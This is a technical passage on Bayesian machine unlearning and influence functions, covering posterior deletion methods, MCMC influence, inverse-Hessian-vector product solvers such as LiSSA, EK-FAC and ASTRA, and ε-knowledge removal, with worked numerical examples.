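They call this the evidence upper bound, which equals KL(q‖p₋ᵢ) plus a constant. The first term keeps q close to the full posterior, and the second favors a poor fit to the deleted datum. The calculation needs the full posterior and the deleted datum, but not the remaining data.

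Montcho, Rue and Filippone (2026), in *Coherent Information Deletion*, give a reason to use the KL divergence here. They prove that, within a broad class of divergences, only multiples of the KL divergence ensure that deleting two data one after the other gives the same result as deleting both at once. They also cover posteriors in which every loss is multiplied by a constant before being combined with the prior. Deletion must then multiply the deleted datum's loss by the same constant, or it will remove too much or too little.

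In practice the full posterior is usually an approximation too, and *Challenges and Pitfalls of Bayesian Unlearning* (2022) objects that nothing guarantees that dividing it by a likelihood will give something close to the posterior from refitting. In the Poisson example, dividing the Gaussian approximation by the likelihood of the 12 produces a function that grows like exp(e^θ) for large θ. Its integral is infinite, so it is not a distribution, and moving q to ever higher rates lowers the evidence upper bound without limit. The exact posterior does not have this problem because it falls off like exp(−4e^θ), which leaves exp(−3e^θ) after the division.

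Nguyen, Low and Jaillet anticipated this problem, because a variational approximation is least reliable where its density is low. They therefore divide by the likelihood only where the density of the approximation exceeds a chosen fraction of its maximum, and leave the approximation unchanged elsewhere. The fraction can range from zero, which gives no protection, to one, which deletes nothing. They also try reversing the arguments of the KL divergence, which they consider less prone to the problem. In the Poisson example, reversing them without the threshold would not be enough, because the target would still have an infinite integral. A search that starts from the full-data fit, as theirs does, can still stop at a plausible local minimum, such as the one in this example with mean 1.147 and variance 0.060.

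### The memory-perturbation equation

Nickl, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *The Memory Perturbation Equation*, avoid the infinite integral by working with an approximation of each loss that has the same form as log q. For a Gaussian q with one parameter, this is a quadratic:

ℓ̂_i(θ) = θ E_q[ℓ_i′] + ½(θ − m)² E_q[ℓ_i″]

At the variational optimum, q is proportional to exp of minus the sum of these quadratics, with one more for the prior. Deleting datum i removes one quadratic from the sum, which gives

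new precision = 1/V − E_q[ℓ_i″]

new mean = m + E_q[ℓ_i′] / (new precision)

Deleting the datum 8 changes the precision to 4 and the mean to 2.8 − 5.2/4 = 1.5. The equation gives both values exactly, as it does whenever the prior and the likelihoods have the same form as q. It also reproduces Cook's deletion formula for linear regression. We get the classical influence function if we evaluate the derivatives at θ̂ instead of averaging them, and differentiate with respect to the datum's weight instead of deleting the datum.

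When the losses have a different form from log q, the equation has an error that Khan (2025), in *Knowledge Adaptation as Posterior Correction*, makes explicit. The quadratics for the remaining data describe their losses around the old q. After a deletion q moves, and those quadratics are out of date. Khan shows that refitting minimises the same objective as removing one quadratic, plus the correction

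Σ_{j≠i} E_q[ℓ_j − ℓ̂_j]

where the sum includes the prior. The memory-perturbation equation ignores this term, while the classical influence function approximates it to second order.

The correction is large in the Poisson example. With all four counts, each quadratic has a curvature of 5, the average count, so removing one quadratic leaves a total precision of 15. But after a refit without the 12, each of the three remaining quadratics has a curvature of 2.67, the new average, and the total precision is 8. The memory-perturbation equation would predict the same loss of precision for any of the four counts, although deleting the 12 removes six times as much precision as deleting the 2.

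Ignoring the correction makes the equation easy to compute. It uses quantities that many training algorithms already compute, so it can estimate influence before training has finished. It predicts that deleting a training example will change the network's output on that example by roughly the error on the example times the variance of the output under q. Nickl and colleagues compared such estimates with retraining on three datasets, each with a different network. The estimates correlated well with the actual changes and roughly preserved their order.

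The quality of the variance also matters. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (2024) applies the equation to ResNet-50, an image classifier, trained on ImageNet with an optimiser that learns a posterior variance for every parameter. The paper compares this optimiser with stochastic gradient descent and AdamW, two standard optimisers that don't learn a variance, so the comparison uses ad hoc substitutes for one.

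Working with averages also removes the need for a smooth loss. A loss that is 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a correct one has zero gradient almost everywhere, but its average under a Gaussian q varies smoothly with m. Nickl and colleagues use the derivative of that average instead.

### Shifting the posterior samples

MCMC produces draws but no parameters to differentiate. *Knowledge Removal in Sampling-Based Bayesian Inference* (Fu, He and Tao, 2022) introduces a parameter by adding the same vector δ to every draw, which shifts the whole distribution without changing its shape. This construction first appeared in the 2021 paper by Fu and colleagues, and the 2022 paper treats the removal of several data points more carefully.

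The best shift is the one that minimises KL(shifted posterior‖p₋ᵢ). Shifting a distribution does not change its average log density, so only the average loss at the shifted positions depends on δ. With datum weights, the energy is

F_w(δ) = E[L_w(θ + δ)]

where the average is over the full-data posterior, which stays fixed as the weights change. At full weight the best shift is zero. The gradient of datum i's term there is E[∇ℓ_i], and the Hessian of the energy is E[∇²L]. The general formula therefore gives

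I_i = ∂δ̂/∂w_i = −(E[∇²L])⁻¹ E[∇ℓ_i]

This is the MCMC influence function. To delete datum i, one replaces every draw θ_s with θ_s − I_i. To delete several data, one subtracts the sum of their influences from every draw. One can estimate both averages from the draws and use a recursion to apply the inverse without forming it.

For the datum 8, the average gradient is −5.2 and the average Hessian is 5, so I_i = 1.04. Subtracting I_i from each draw moves their mean from 2.8 to 1.76, the same value the covariance formula gives. But the variance of the draws stays at 0.2, although deleting the datum would raise it to 0.25.

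### The assumptions and the error bound

Fu, He and Tao prove that when K of the N data are removed, the best shift equals minus the sum of their influences, with an error of order K²/N². Their proof assumes that the sampler has drawn from the exact posterior and that three conditions hold:

- For small shifts, the average loss E[ℓ_i(θ + δ)] of every possible datum is strongly convex in δ, which means its curvature is above some positive number in every direction. The prior's term must be strongly convex too.
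- These averages have bounded slopes, and their first and second derivatives change at a bounded rate.
- As the weight of the removed data falls from 1 to 0, a best shift continues to exist and remains in the region where the other conditions hold.

The order of the error comes from a Taylor expansion in the weight. The removed data contribute K gradients, while the Hessian is a sum over about N data, so the first derivative of the shift is of order K/N. Differentiating again adds another factor of K/N, so the second-order term, which the first-order estimate omits, is of order (K/N)². For variational parameters, Fu and colleagues prove an error of order 1/N² for a single datum under similar assumptions.

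The first condition is weaker than ordinary convexity in one respect, because averaging can make a loss convex when the original isn't. But it applies to each datum separately, which rules out even linear regression with two coefficients. The squared error on one datum has zero curvature in any direction that changes the coefficients but not the prediction for that datum. The proof uses this condition only to show that the combined curvature of the remaining data grows in proportion to N. The same argument would work if one assumed this growth directly, and many regressions would then qualify.

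The bound also covers only the gap between the estimate and the best shift, and even the best-shifted posterior can differ from the one obtained by refitting. In the four-number example, the KL divergence to the posterior without the datum 8 is 3.392 before any shift. The best shift, −1.3, leaves a divergence of 0.012 because the variance is still wrong. The estimated shift, −1.04, leaves 0.147. Most of this remaining error comes from the first-order extrapolation, which again gives 80% of the move. As N grows, with the number of parameters and removed data fixed, the extrapolation error shrinks faster than the shift.

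### Why the averaged Hessian is never negative

The classical influence function can be unreliable when the Hessian has negative curvature in some direction, as it often does in neural networks. The MCMC influence function uses the Hessian averaged over the posterior, and under the exact posterior this average cannot have negative curvature.

The proof is an integration by parts. Since p is proportional to exp(−L), its derivative with respect to θ_j is ∂_j p = −p ∂_j L. Then

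E[∂_j ∂_k L] = ∫ p ∂_j(∂_k L) dθ = −∫ (∂_j p)(∂_k L) dθ = ∫ p (∂_j L)(∂_k L) dθ

provided that p ∂_k L vanishes at infinity, so there is no boundary term. In matrix form,

E[∇²L] = E[∇L ∇Lᵀ]

The averaged Hessian's curvature along any direction v is therefore E[(vᵀ∇L)²]. This is the average of a square, so it can be zero only if L is constant along v everywhere. But then exp(−L) would have an infinite integral and there would be no posterior. So for a smooth loss on an unbounded parameter space, the averaged Hessian always has an inverse.

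With a flat prior, accurate measurements of θ² can put θ near 2 or −2, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 around each value. The curvature of the total loss is then about 100 at each peak and −50 at zero. The posterior average of the curvature is about 99, because draws almost never fall between the peaks.

In practice the guarantee is weaker, for three reasons:

- The identity holds for the exact posterior, and SGLD draws from a neural network may be biased.
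- An average over a few draws can have negative eigenvalues even if the exact average has none. Averaging the products ∇L ∇Lᵀ avoids negative eigenvalues, but with fewer draws than parameters the result has no inverse, and gradients from small batches inflate it with their own noise.
- The gradient must not jump. If L is |θ|, the computed curvature is zero everywhere except at the kink, while the average squared gradient is 1. Networks with rectified linear units have many such kinks, and the software's second derivatives miss the curvature concentrated there.

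### The part of the influence that a shift misses

The same integration by parts shows that E[∇φ] = Cov(φ, ∇L) for any smooth φ. This allows an exact comparison between the MCMC influence function and the covariance formula. To first order, the effect of the shift on the posterior average of φ is

E[∇φ]ᵀ I_i = −E[∇φ]ᵀ (E[∇²L])⁻¹ E[∇ℓ_i]

This is the classical formula with every derivative averaged over the posterior. Replacing each average by its equivalent covariance turns it into

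−Cov(φ, ∇L) · Var(∇L)⁻¹ · Cov(∇L, ℓ_i)

Suppose we predict φ and ℓ_i separately from ∇L by linear regression across the posterior draws. The expression above is the negative covariance of the two predictions. The covariance formula uses φ and ℓ_i themselves, so the shift leaves out the covariance between the two prediction errors.

If the posterior is Gaussian, ∇L is a linear function of θ, so the prediction of θ is perfect and the shift gives the correct influence on the mean. The squared distance from the mean is uncorrelated with ∇L, so the shift gives zero influence on the variance. For other posteriors, even the influence on the mean can be wrong. In the Poisson example, the MCMC influence function of the count 12 is 0.350, but the posterior mean changes at a rate of 0.365. The following table compares each method's predictions for the posterior of the log rate after deleting the 12.

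| Method | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance formula | 1.219 | 0.083 |
| Variational influence on mean and variance | 1.219 | 0.080 |
| Memory-perturbation equation | 1.118 | 0.067 |
| MCMC influence function | 1.234 | 0.051 |
| Exact posterior without the 12 | 0.917 | 0.133 |

None of the approximations is accurate, because the count of 12 makes up 60% of the total. The memory-perturbation equation comes closest for the mean because it lowers the precision before computing the new mean. For the variance, it is less accurate than the variational influence because it ignores the correction for the other three counts. The shift is the least accurate in both columns.

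Fu, He and Tao acknowledge that shifting the posterior cannot in general reproduce the one obtained by refitting, since the two have different shapes. When there are several modes, this difference in shape can account for most of the effect of deleting a datum. For example, suppose a posterior has peaks at 2 and −2, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and two-thirds of the probability is at the positive peak. One datum is a direct reading of θ, with value −1 and noise standard deviation 2. Its loss is 1 higher at the positive peak than at the negative one, so deleting it multiplies the odds of a positive θ by e. The probability of the positive peak rises from 0.667 to 0.845, and the posterior mean rises from 0.67 to 1.38.

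The average gradient of this datum's loss is 0.417 and the average Hessian is about 100, so the MCMC influence function moves every draw up by 0.004. Both peaks move, but neither gains probability. The covariance formula predicts a mean of 1.56, which is too high but captures the effect.

Neural networks have many modes because swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their connections, does not change any prediction. Every good setting of the parameters therefore has many equally good copies, and with a prior that treats the units alike, the exact posterior covers all the copies equally. The average gradient of a datum's loss, and therefore the shift, is then the same for every unit in the layer. In a network that uses the tanh function, reversing the sign of every parameter into and out of a hidden unit also leaves the predictions unchanged. If the prior is symmetric about zero,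 the average gradient for those parameters is zero, so the shift would not move them, whichever datum was deleted. The method can therefore give useful results for such a network only if the sampler stays near one copy, which samplers for large networks usually do.

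## Computing the inverse-Hessian-vector product by recursion and Monte Carlo averaging

Computing the MCMC influence function requires multiplying an averaged gradient by the inverse of an averaged Hessian. The classical influence function requires the same operation, but with the gradient and Hessian evaluated at a single point. With one parameter, this is a division. With a million parameters, the Hessian has 10¹² entries and takes up four terabytes in single precision. Inverting it by standard methods would take on the order of 10¹⁸ operations, because the number of operations grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Practical methods compute H⁻¹v for a given vector v by repeatedly multiplying vectors by the Hessian H, without ever forming the matrix.

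### Multiplying by the Hessian without storing it

The product Hu has only d entries, and two gradient computations are enough to find it. The first gives ∇L(θ). The second takes the gradient of the scalar uᵀ∇L(θ) with respect to θ, which gives Hu.

For example, let L = θ_1²θ_2. The gradient is (2θ_1θ_2, θ_1²), and its inner product with u is 2θ_1θ_2u_1 + θ_1²u_2. Differentiating this with respect to θ_1 and θ_2 gives

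(2θ_2u_1 + 2θ_1u_2, 2θ_1u_1)

which is the Hessian times u. Automatic differentiation software handles both steps, and Fu and colleagues compute their products this way. The time is a small multiple of the time for one gradient, and the memory grows in proportion to d instead of d².

In some models, such as logistic regression, the Hessian of one datum's loss is a number times the outer product of the input vector with itself, so multiplying it by u takes one inner product and one rescaling of the input vector. Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan (2016), in *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time*, use this to keep the time for each product proportional to the number of non-zero entries in the input vector.

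### The series and the recursion

For a number a between 0 and 2, the geometric series gives

1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …

The same works for matrices. Let K_j be the sum I + (I − H) + … + (I − H)^j. If we multiply it by H, written as I − (I − H), all the middle terms cancel:

H K_j = I − (I − H)^(j+1)

The last term shrinks to zero if every eigenvalue of H lies strictly between 0 and 2, and K_j then approaches H⁻¹. To apply K_j to a vector v, start from x_0 = v and repeat

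x_j = v + (I − H) x_{j−1}

Each step takes one Hessian-vector product and two vector additions.

The eigenvalues of the total loss's Hessian H grow with the number of data points, so they usually exceed 2. We can instead run the recursion with cH, where c is a positive constant small enough that all eigenvalues of cH lie between 0 and 2. The recursion then converges to (cH)⁻¹v, which we multiply by c to get H⁻¹v.

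For the earlier measurements 1, 2, 3 and 8, the total loss has curvature 5 everywhere, and the average gradient of the loss on the datum 8 is −5.2, so we want H⁻¹v = 1.04, with H = 5 and v = 5.2. With c = 1/4, cH is 1.25, and the values of cx_j are 1.3, 0.975, 1.056 and 1.036, which converge to 1.04, alternating above and below it. With c = 1/2, cH is 2.5, and the values are 2.6, −1.3 and 4.55, which continue to alternate in sign and eventually grow in magnitude without bound.

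With one parameter we could choose c = 1/5 and get the answer immediately, but with many parameters the same c applies to every direction. The steepest direction limits how large c can be, so the scaled eigenvalues in the flat directions are tiny.

An analyst can reduce the number of runs by choosing v well. The classical influence of datum i is −∇φᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ_i. Because H is symmetric, one run with v = ∇φ gives H⁻¹∇φ, and the influence of any datum i is minus the inner product of that vector with ∇ℓ_i. Bae and colleagues point out that each test example therefore needs only one run, however many training data there are. Deleting data requires the whole displacement of the parameters, so the analyst sums the gradients of the data to be removed and runs the recursion once on the total.

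### What a short run leaves out

The formula for H K_j also gives the exact error from stopping at index j. In a direction where cH has eigenvalue a, the result is missing a fraction (1 − a)^(j+1) of the answer.

| Scaled eigenvalue a | Missing at j = 32 | Missing at j = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3% | effectively 0 |
| 0.01 | 72% | 0.004% |
| 0.001 | 97% | 37% |
| 0.0001 | 99.7% | 90% |

The true inverse of a is 1/a, which can be arbitrarily large, but a sum of j + 1 terms that are each at most 1 can't exceed j + 1. A short run therefore treats every very flat direction as if its curvature were about 1/(j + 1). This resembles damping, which adds λ to every eigenvalue of H. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) derives that stopping after J terms acts approximately like extra damping of 1/(cJ). For the 33 terms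 up to j = 32, this predicts a shortfall of 75% at a = 0.01, close to the actual 72%. At a = 0.1 it predicts 23%, but the actual shortfall is 3%, so the correspondence holds only for flat directions.

When the recursion is used to delete a record, this error can leave almost all of the record's influence in place. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 records, c is 1/10,000, and only one person's record provides information about some parameter. If the record and the prior each contribute curvature 1 in that direction, the scaled eigenvalue is 0.0002, and with j = 32 the recursion makes less than 1% of the required correction. Unusual records are the most exposed to this error, and the people they describe may have the strongest reasons for wanting them deleted.

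A negative eigenvalue makes the series diverge, but this may not be obvious after a few terms. For an eigenvalue a = −0.01, the inverse is −100. The sum up to j = 32 is 39, which is a plausible size but has the wrong sign, and by j = 1,000 the sum is 2.1 million. Fu and colleagues require the Hessian to have norm at most 1 for the series, but a matrix with negative eigenvalues can also meet that condition. Their use of the series is still sound in principle, because the exact posterior average of the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues.

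For a Hessian at a single point, the usual fix for negative eigenvalues is to use the Gauss–Newton Hessian instead. It keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs, but treats the outputs as linear in the parameters. If the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are, the Gauss–Newton Hessian has no negative eigenvalues. In the example where accurate measurements of θ² put θ near 2 or −2, it leaves the curvature at the peaks unchanged and changes the curvature at θ = 0 from −50 to 0.

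Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions*, multiply a vector u by this matrix without differentiating twice. They run the network at θ + 0.01u and θ − 0.01u and use the difference between the outputs to measure how the output changes along u. Combining this difference with one more forward pass and one backward pass gives the product. This method let them run the recursion for language models with 7 billion parameters on a single machine with four GPUs.

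*HyperINF* (2024) cites doubts about whether the recursion is stable and uses Schulz's method instead. This method improves an estimate X of the whole inverse of the Hessian H by replacing it with X(2I − HX), which squares the error I − HX. Starting from X = I, ten steps give the same estimate as the first 1,024 terms of the series. But X is a full matrix, so the method only suits Hessians small enough to store.

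### Averaging over posterior draws

The MCMC influence function adds a second approximation because its Hessian and gradient are both averages over the posterior, which Fu and colleagues estimate from five draws. In their Gaussian mixture experiment, where the model locates the centres of four clusters among 2,000 points, they run the recursion to j = 32 and set c to 1 divided by the number of remaining data points.

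These settings are reasonable for that model. If the clusters are equally large and well separated, about a quarter of the data determine each centre. The scaled eigenvalues are then about 0.25, and the run falls short of the answer by less than 0.01%. Fu and colleagues later remove 800 points. If this left a cluster with 100 of the remaining 1,200 points, its scaled eigenvalue would be about 0.08 and the run would fall short by about 6%.

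Five draws also make the average itself noisy, and inverting a noisy average introduces a bias. Since 1/H is a convex function of H, underestimates of H raise the inverse by more than equal overestimates lower it. The Poisson example with the counts 2, 3, 3 and 12 allows an exact calculation. The curvature of the total loss is 4e^θ, which under the posterior has a gamma distribution with mean 20. The average of S independent draws has an expected inverse of

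S / (20S − 1)

The correct value is 1/20. One draw gives 1/19 on average, which is 5% too high, and five draws give 5/99, which is 1% too high. In this model the bias matters less than the random error, which is about 10% with five draws.

Agarwal and colleagues avoid the bias by using a fresh, independent sample of the Hessian at each step:

x_j = v + (I − cH_j) x_{j−1}

H_j is independent of x_{j−1}, which depends only on earlier samples, so the average of their product is the product of their averages. Taking averages of both sides gives

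E[x_j] = v + (I − c E[H]) E[x_{j−1}]

This is the original recursion with the exact averaged Hessian. The expected value of each x_j therefore equals the truncated series, so its only bias is the truncation error. Agarwal and colleagues developed the method, which they call LiSSA, for fitting convex models, and their H_j is the Hessian of the loss on one randomly chosen datum. The argument also works if H_j comes from a random batch of data at a random posterior draw. Each step then requires only one Hessian-vector product on one batch, so averaging over the posterior takes no more computation per step than working at a single parameter value.

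Each step of the recursion needs a new, independent draw. If each step instead picks at random from five stored draws, the recursion converges on average to the inverse of those five draws' mean Hessian, and the estimate is biased again. Neighbouring states of a Markov chain aren't independent either, so the H_j should come from states far apart in the chain.

An unbiased result can still be noisy. In the Poisson example, suppose we know the average gradient exactly and use a fresh draw for each H_j. With c = 1/20, the random error levels off at 23%, and more steps don't reduce it because each one adds new noise. With c = 1/200, the error falls to 5%, but the scaled eigenvalue is 0.1 instead of 1, so the recursion needs dozens of steps.

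Agarwal and colleagues reduce the noise by averaging several independent runs. Their theory depends on the condition number κ, which is roughly the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. They prove that about 2κ log(4κ) steps suffice, or 1,200 for κ = 100. Their bound on the noise requires a number of runs proportional to κ², but they consider this pessimistic, and in their experiments one run was often enough. This may not hold for influence functions, because an optimiser can correct a slightly wrong step with the next one, but an influence estimate is the final result and has no later step to correct it.

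### When few draws make the average negative

A Hessian averaged over a few draws can easily have negative eigenvalues, even though the exact average has none. For example, with a single measurement z of θ, Cauchy noise and a flat prior, the loss is log(1 + (z − θ)²) plus a constant. Its curvature is negative whenever θ is more than one unit from z, and half the posterior lies in that region. The exact average of the curvature is 0.5, but five independent draws all fall in the negative region with probability 1/32, so their average curvature is negative at least that often.

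This may be tolerable with one parameter, but in a model with 100 independent parameters of this kind, a five-draw average has at least one negative eigenvalue with probability over 95%. A negative eigenvalue makes the recursion diverge, however small c is.

Fresh draws at each step are safer, because the other steps outweigh those with negative curvature. But they require a smaller c. In the Cauchy example, the average of x_j converges for any c below 4. Its variance stays finite only if the average of (1 − cH_j)², which is 1 − c + 7c²/8, is below 1, so c must be below 8/7. At c = 2, the average of x_j is exactly right at every step, but the variance grows at least 2.5-fold per step, so a single run is useless even though the estimate is unbiased.

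Klochkov and Liu prove that the same thing can happen in an ordinary classification model when the batches are too small. In their example, the randomness comes from the choice of data rather than from posterior draws.

### Choosing the step size, batch size and length

Subtracting x_{j−1} from both sides of the recursion shows that it is gradient descent on the quadratic function ½uᵀHu − uᵀv, whose minimum is at H⁻¹v. Results about stochastic gradient descent therefore apply to it. Klochkov and Liu use this to derive rules for three settings that people had mostly chosen by trial and error. They average the losses over the data, where this account sums them, so their step size η is c times N. With damping λ, the rules are:

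- Set η to 1/(largest eigenvalue + λ).
- Make the batch at least about twice the trace of H (the sum of its eigenvalues) divided by its largest eigenvalue.
- Run for a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηλ).

Hessian-vector products are enough to estimate both the trace and the largest eigenvalue of H. If g is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers, the average of gᵀHg over many draws of g approaches the trace. To estimate the largest eigenvalue, Klochkov and Liu project H onto a few thousand random directions and compute the largest eigenvalue of the resulting small matrix.

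The table gives their measurements for two image classifiers and three language models, along with the settings that follow from those measurements when λ = 5. Batch sizes for the language models are in tokens, the word fragments these models process.

| Model | Parameters | Largest eigenvalue | Step size | Minimum batch | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 270 | 0.003 | 100 | 150 |
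| ResNet-50 | 25 million | 470 | 0.002 | about 90 | 200 |
| OPT | 1.3 billion | 780 | 0.001 | 30 | 500 |
| Llama-1 | 7 billion | 1,600 | 0.0005 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 5,600 | 0.0002 | 200 | 2,000 |

Klochkov and Liu list a minimum batch of 5 for ResNet-50, but their own rule and measurements give about 90. The requirement is easy to meet for language models, because one passage usually contains more than 200 tokens.

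These eigenvalues also show that the settings for the Gaussian mixture model would not work for such networks. Setting c to one over the number of data points gives η = 1, which is over a hundred times too large for ResNet-18 and thousands of times too large for Mistral.

The step counts in the table are low because the damping is heavy. With λ = 5, damping alone removes more than half the contribution of any direction with curvature below 5. Stopping after about 2/(ηλ) steps, as in the table, also leaves out up to 14% of the damped answer in the flattest directions. Reducing λ to 0.05 would multiply the steps by 100, to about 200,000 for Mistral. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) also describes the method as slow, since each step takes at least as long as computing a gradient and accurate results often need thousands of steps.

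Klochkov and Liu tested the rules on ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 with 25 training images and 500 test images. They compared the estimates with the constrained response that Bae and colleagues proposed as a standard, in which the network must stay close to its current state. The two agreed well for some training images and were both close to zero for others. For a third group, both were large but disagreed, probably because the network had moved too far for a quadratic approximation to hold, which a better solver would not fix.

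They also checked the rule for batches by running ResNet-18 for 1,000 steps. Batches of 100 and 200 converged faster than batches of 10, even after averaging ten runs with the small batches to equalise the amount of data.

### Approximating the curvature layer by layer

A different approach is to replace H with a matrix that is easy to invert. The most widely used version for neural networks is EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature. It starts from the Gauss–Newton Hessian, which for cross-entropy loss equals the average outer product of the gradient with itself, provided one draws the labels from the model's own predictions. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, describe the procedure:

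1. Ignore the curvature that links different layers, so that each layer has its own matrix.
2. Within a layer, the gradient for each weight is the weight's input times the gradient at its output. Let A be the average outer product of the layer's inputs with themselves, and B the same for the gradients at its outputs. Approximate the layer's curvature by the Kronecker product of A and B, which contains every entry of A times every entry of B.
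3. Compute the eigenvectors of A and B. Their products are the eigenvectors of the approximate curvature.
4. Along each of these directions, measure the average squared gradient and use it as the eigenvalue.

To apply the inverse to a vector, one expresses the vector in this basis, divides each component by its eigenvalue plus the damping, and transforms back.

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its curvature matrix has 10¹² entries. A and B have only a million entries each. EK-FAC stores their eigenvectors and one eigenvalue per weight, which together take up three times as much memory as the layer.

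The second step assumes that a layer's inputs are statistically independent of the gradients at its outputs. Suppose a layer has a single weight, and the input and the output gradient are both 1 for half the data and both 0 for the rest. The weight's true average squared gradient is 0.5, but multiplying the average squared input by the average squared output gradient gives 0.25. The fourth step corrects this by computing the average squared gradient directly. In larger layers it corrects the size of the curvature along each direction in the basis, but the directions may still be wrong. Kreer and colleagues note that more data will not remove this kind of error.

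Bao and colleagues compared several methods on a small language model with about 1.6 million analysed parameters. They estimated the influence of 500 training passages on each of ten test passages. As a reference, they used conjugate gradient, an iterative solver that chooses its search directions to converge in fewer steps than plain gradient descent. It works poorly when the matrix-vector products are noisy.

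| Method | Rank correlation with conjugate gradient | Preparation | Time per test passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradient | – | none | 15 minutes |
| LiSSA | 0.52 | none | 75 minutes |
| EK-FAC | 0.61 | 70 minutes | 3.6 seconds |
| Inner product of gradients, no Hessian | 0.22 | none | 5.8 seconds |

EK-FAC is clearly the most practical method, and its preparation becomes worthwhile after five test passages. The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. Conjugate gradient and LiSSA should approach the same answer if they solve the same damped problem, so their correlation of only 0.52 suggests that at least one of them hadn't converged. If that was conjugate gradient, the reference was wrong. None of these correlations measures how well a method predicts the results of retraining.

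### Using EK-FAC to speed up the recursion

EK-FAC is fast but has an error that extra computation cannot reduce, while the recursion can get as close as one likes but is slow. Wang and colleagues combine them in a method they call ASTRA. Each step computes the remaining error (H_j + λI)x_{j−1} − v from a fresh batch, as the ordinary recursion does. It then multiplies this error by the EK-FAC inverse before subtracting it, a technique called preconditioning:

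x_j = x_{j−1} − α (P + λI)⁻¹ [(H_j + λI) x_{j−1} − v]

where P is the EK-FAC approximation, H_j is the Gauss–Newton Hessian of the batch and α is the step size. Starting from zero with α = 1, the first step gives exactly the EK-FAC answer, and later steps correct it.

An example with two directions, with curvatures of 1 and 0.01, shows why this helps. The plain recursion with c = 1 needs 459 terms to bring the shortfall in the flat direction below 1%. If a preconditioner estimates the curvatures as 0.8 and 0.0125, which are off by 20% and 25%, dividing the true curvatures by the estimates gives 1.25 and 0.8. Both are close to 1, so four terms are enough to bring the error in each direction below 1%.

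With real networks the gain is smaller because the batches are noisy, so Wang and colleagues used a step size of 0.01 in the runs for their convergence plots. ASTRA usually converged within 200 steps. The plain recursion progressed slowly, and its best step size ranged from 0.01 to 1 across tasks.

Wang and colleagues evaluated the influence estimates with the linear datamodelling score. To compute it, one retrains the model on many random subsets of the data and records an outcome for each, such as the error on a test example. One also predicts each outcome by summing the influences of the data in the subset. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outcomes. They used 100 subsets, each containing half the data, and retrained several times on each to average out the randomness of training. For GPT-2, a small language model, this meant fine-tuning 1,000 models.

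ASTRA scored about 0.5 in many experiments, and often 0.6 after averaging the influence estimates from several separately trained networks. It beat EK-FAC in almost every setting. The largest gain was on ResNet-9, a convolutional image classifier, where ASTRA scored 0.6 and EK-FAC scored 0.25 after averaging over networks. This gap is probably due to EK-FAC's additional assumptions about convolutional layers, including that derivatives at different positions in the image are uncorrelated.

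The gain also depended on flat directions. For two image datasets, Wang and colleagues restricted the solution to directions with curvature above a threshold, which they varied from 0.1 down to 0.00001. Leaving out the flatter directions lowered the score considerably. The recursion converged first in the steep directions, and the score kept rising long afterwards as the flat ones converged. Stopping the recursion early therefore loses information that helps predict the results of retraining.

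Klochkov and Liu offer a possible reason why flat directions are informative. They took ten sentences about historical or scientific facts, paraphrased each one, and compared the gradients of all 20 in the OPT language model. The gradients of unrelated sentences looked more alike before they applied the damped inverse Hessian than after. They suggest that the steep directions reflect features common to most text, such as grammar, and the flat ones reflect specific content. Ten pairs of sentences are weak evidence, but the explanation fits Wang and colleagues' results.

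These findings seem to conflict with those of Bae and colleagues, who found that error in the inverse-Hessian-vector product contributed little to the gap between influence estimates and retraining. But Bae and colleagues counted damping as a separate, major source of error. Stopping the recursion early acts as damping, so it can have a large effect even when a carefully run solver adds little error of its own. EK-FAC's structural error is separate from both, and ASTRA's results on ResNet-9 suggest that it can be serious.

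Wang and colleagues evaluate the curvature at one trained network, but their update could also compute the MCMC influence function. If each H_j comes from a random batch at a fresh posterior draw, the recursion settles, on average, at the x that the posterior average of H, plus damping, maps to v. The preconditioner P affects only the speed and the noise, so factors computed once at a single network would be enough as long as the draws stay near it. If the draws were spread over several distant modes, those factors would describe the curvature poorly, and the recursion would need more and smaller steps.

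## Removing data from a learned posterior

When a company deletes a person's record from its database, any model already trained on that record stays the same. *Langevin Unlearning* (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that models can memorise their training data, so the record may still leak. Privacy laws give people a right to deletion but set no numerical standard for trained models, so researchers have proposed their own.

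### The definition of ε-knowledge removal

Fu, He and Tao compare two distributions over the parameters. The processed distribution is the output of a removal algorithm that starts from the learned posterior. The retrained distribution is what the same inference method would produce from the remaining data alone. The algorithm performs ε-knowledge removal if

KL(processed ‖ retrained) ≤ ε

A smaller ε is better, and at zero the distributions are identical. The divergence is the average evidence, in log odds, that a draw from the processed distribution provides about which of the two distributions it came from. Evidence from independent draws adds up, so releasing 100 draws multiplies the divergence by 100.

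Fu, He and Tao's algorithm subtracts the MCMC influence function from every posterior draw, which shifts the distribution without changing its shape. They prove that removing K of the N data this way achieves

ε = KL(best shift ‖ retrained) + O(K⁴/N³)

The first term is the divergence that remains after the best shift, because a shift doesn't correct the shape. The second term comes from estimating the shift to first order, which leaves an error of order K²/N². Near its minimum, the divergence grows with the square of this error times a curvature of order N, which gives K⁴/N³.

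When we delete the 8 from the measurements 1, 2, 3 and 8, the two terms are 0.012 and 0.135, compared with a divergence of 3.39 before removal. The second term is negligible when we delete one datum from a large dataset. When we delete K data from a dataset of N, it stays small only if K is well below N^(3/4), which is about 3,300 for a dataset of 50,000.

### Experiments on mixtures and neural networks

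Fu, He and Tao first tried the algorithm on a Gaussian mixture model of 2,000 points in four clusters. They removed 400 points from each of two clusters, four points at a time. In their plots, the cluster centres produced by the algorithm lie close to those from retraining without the removed points.

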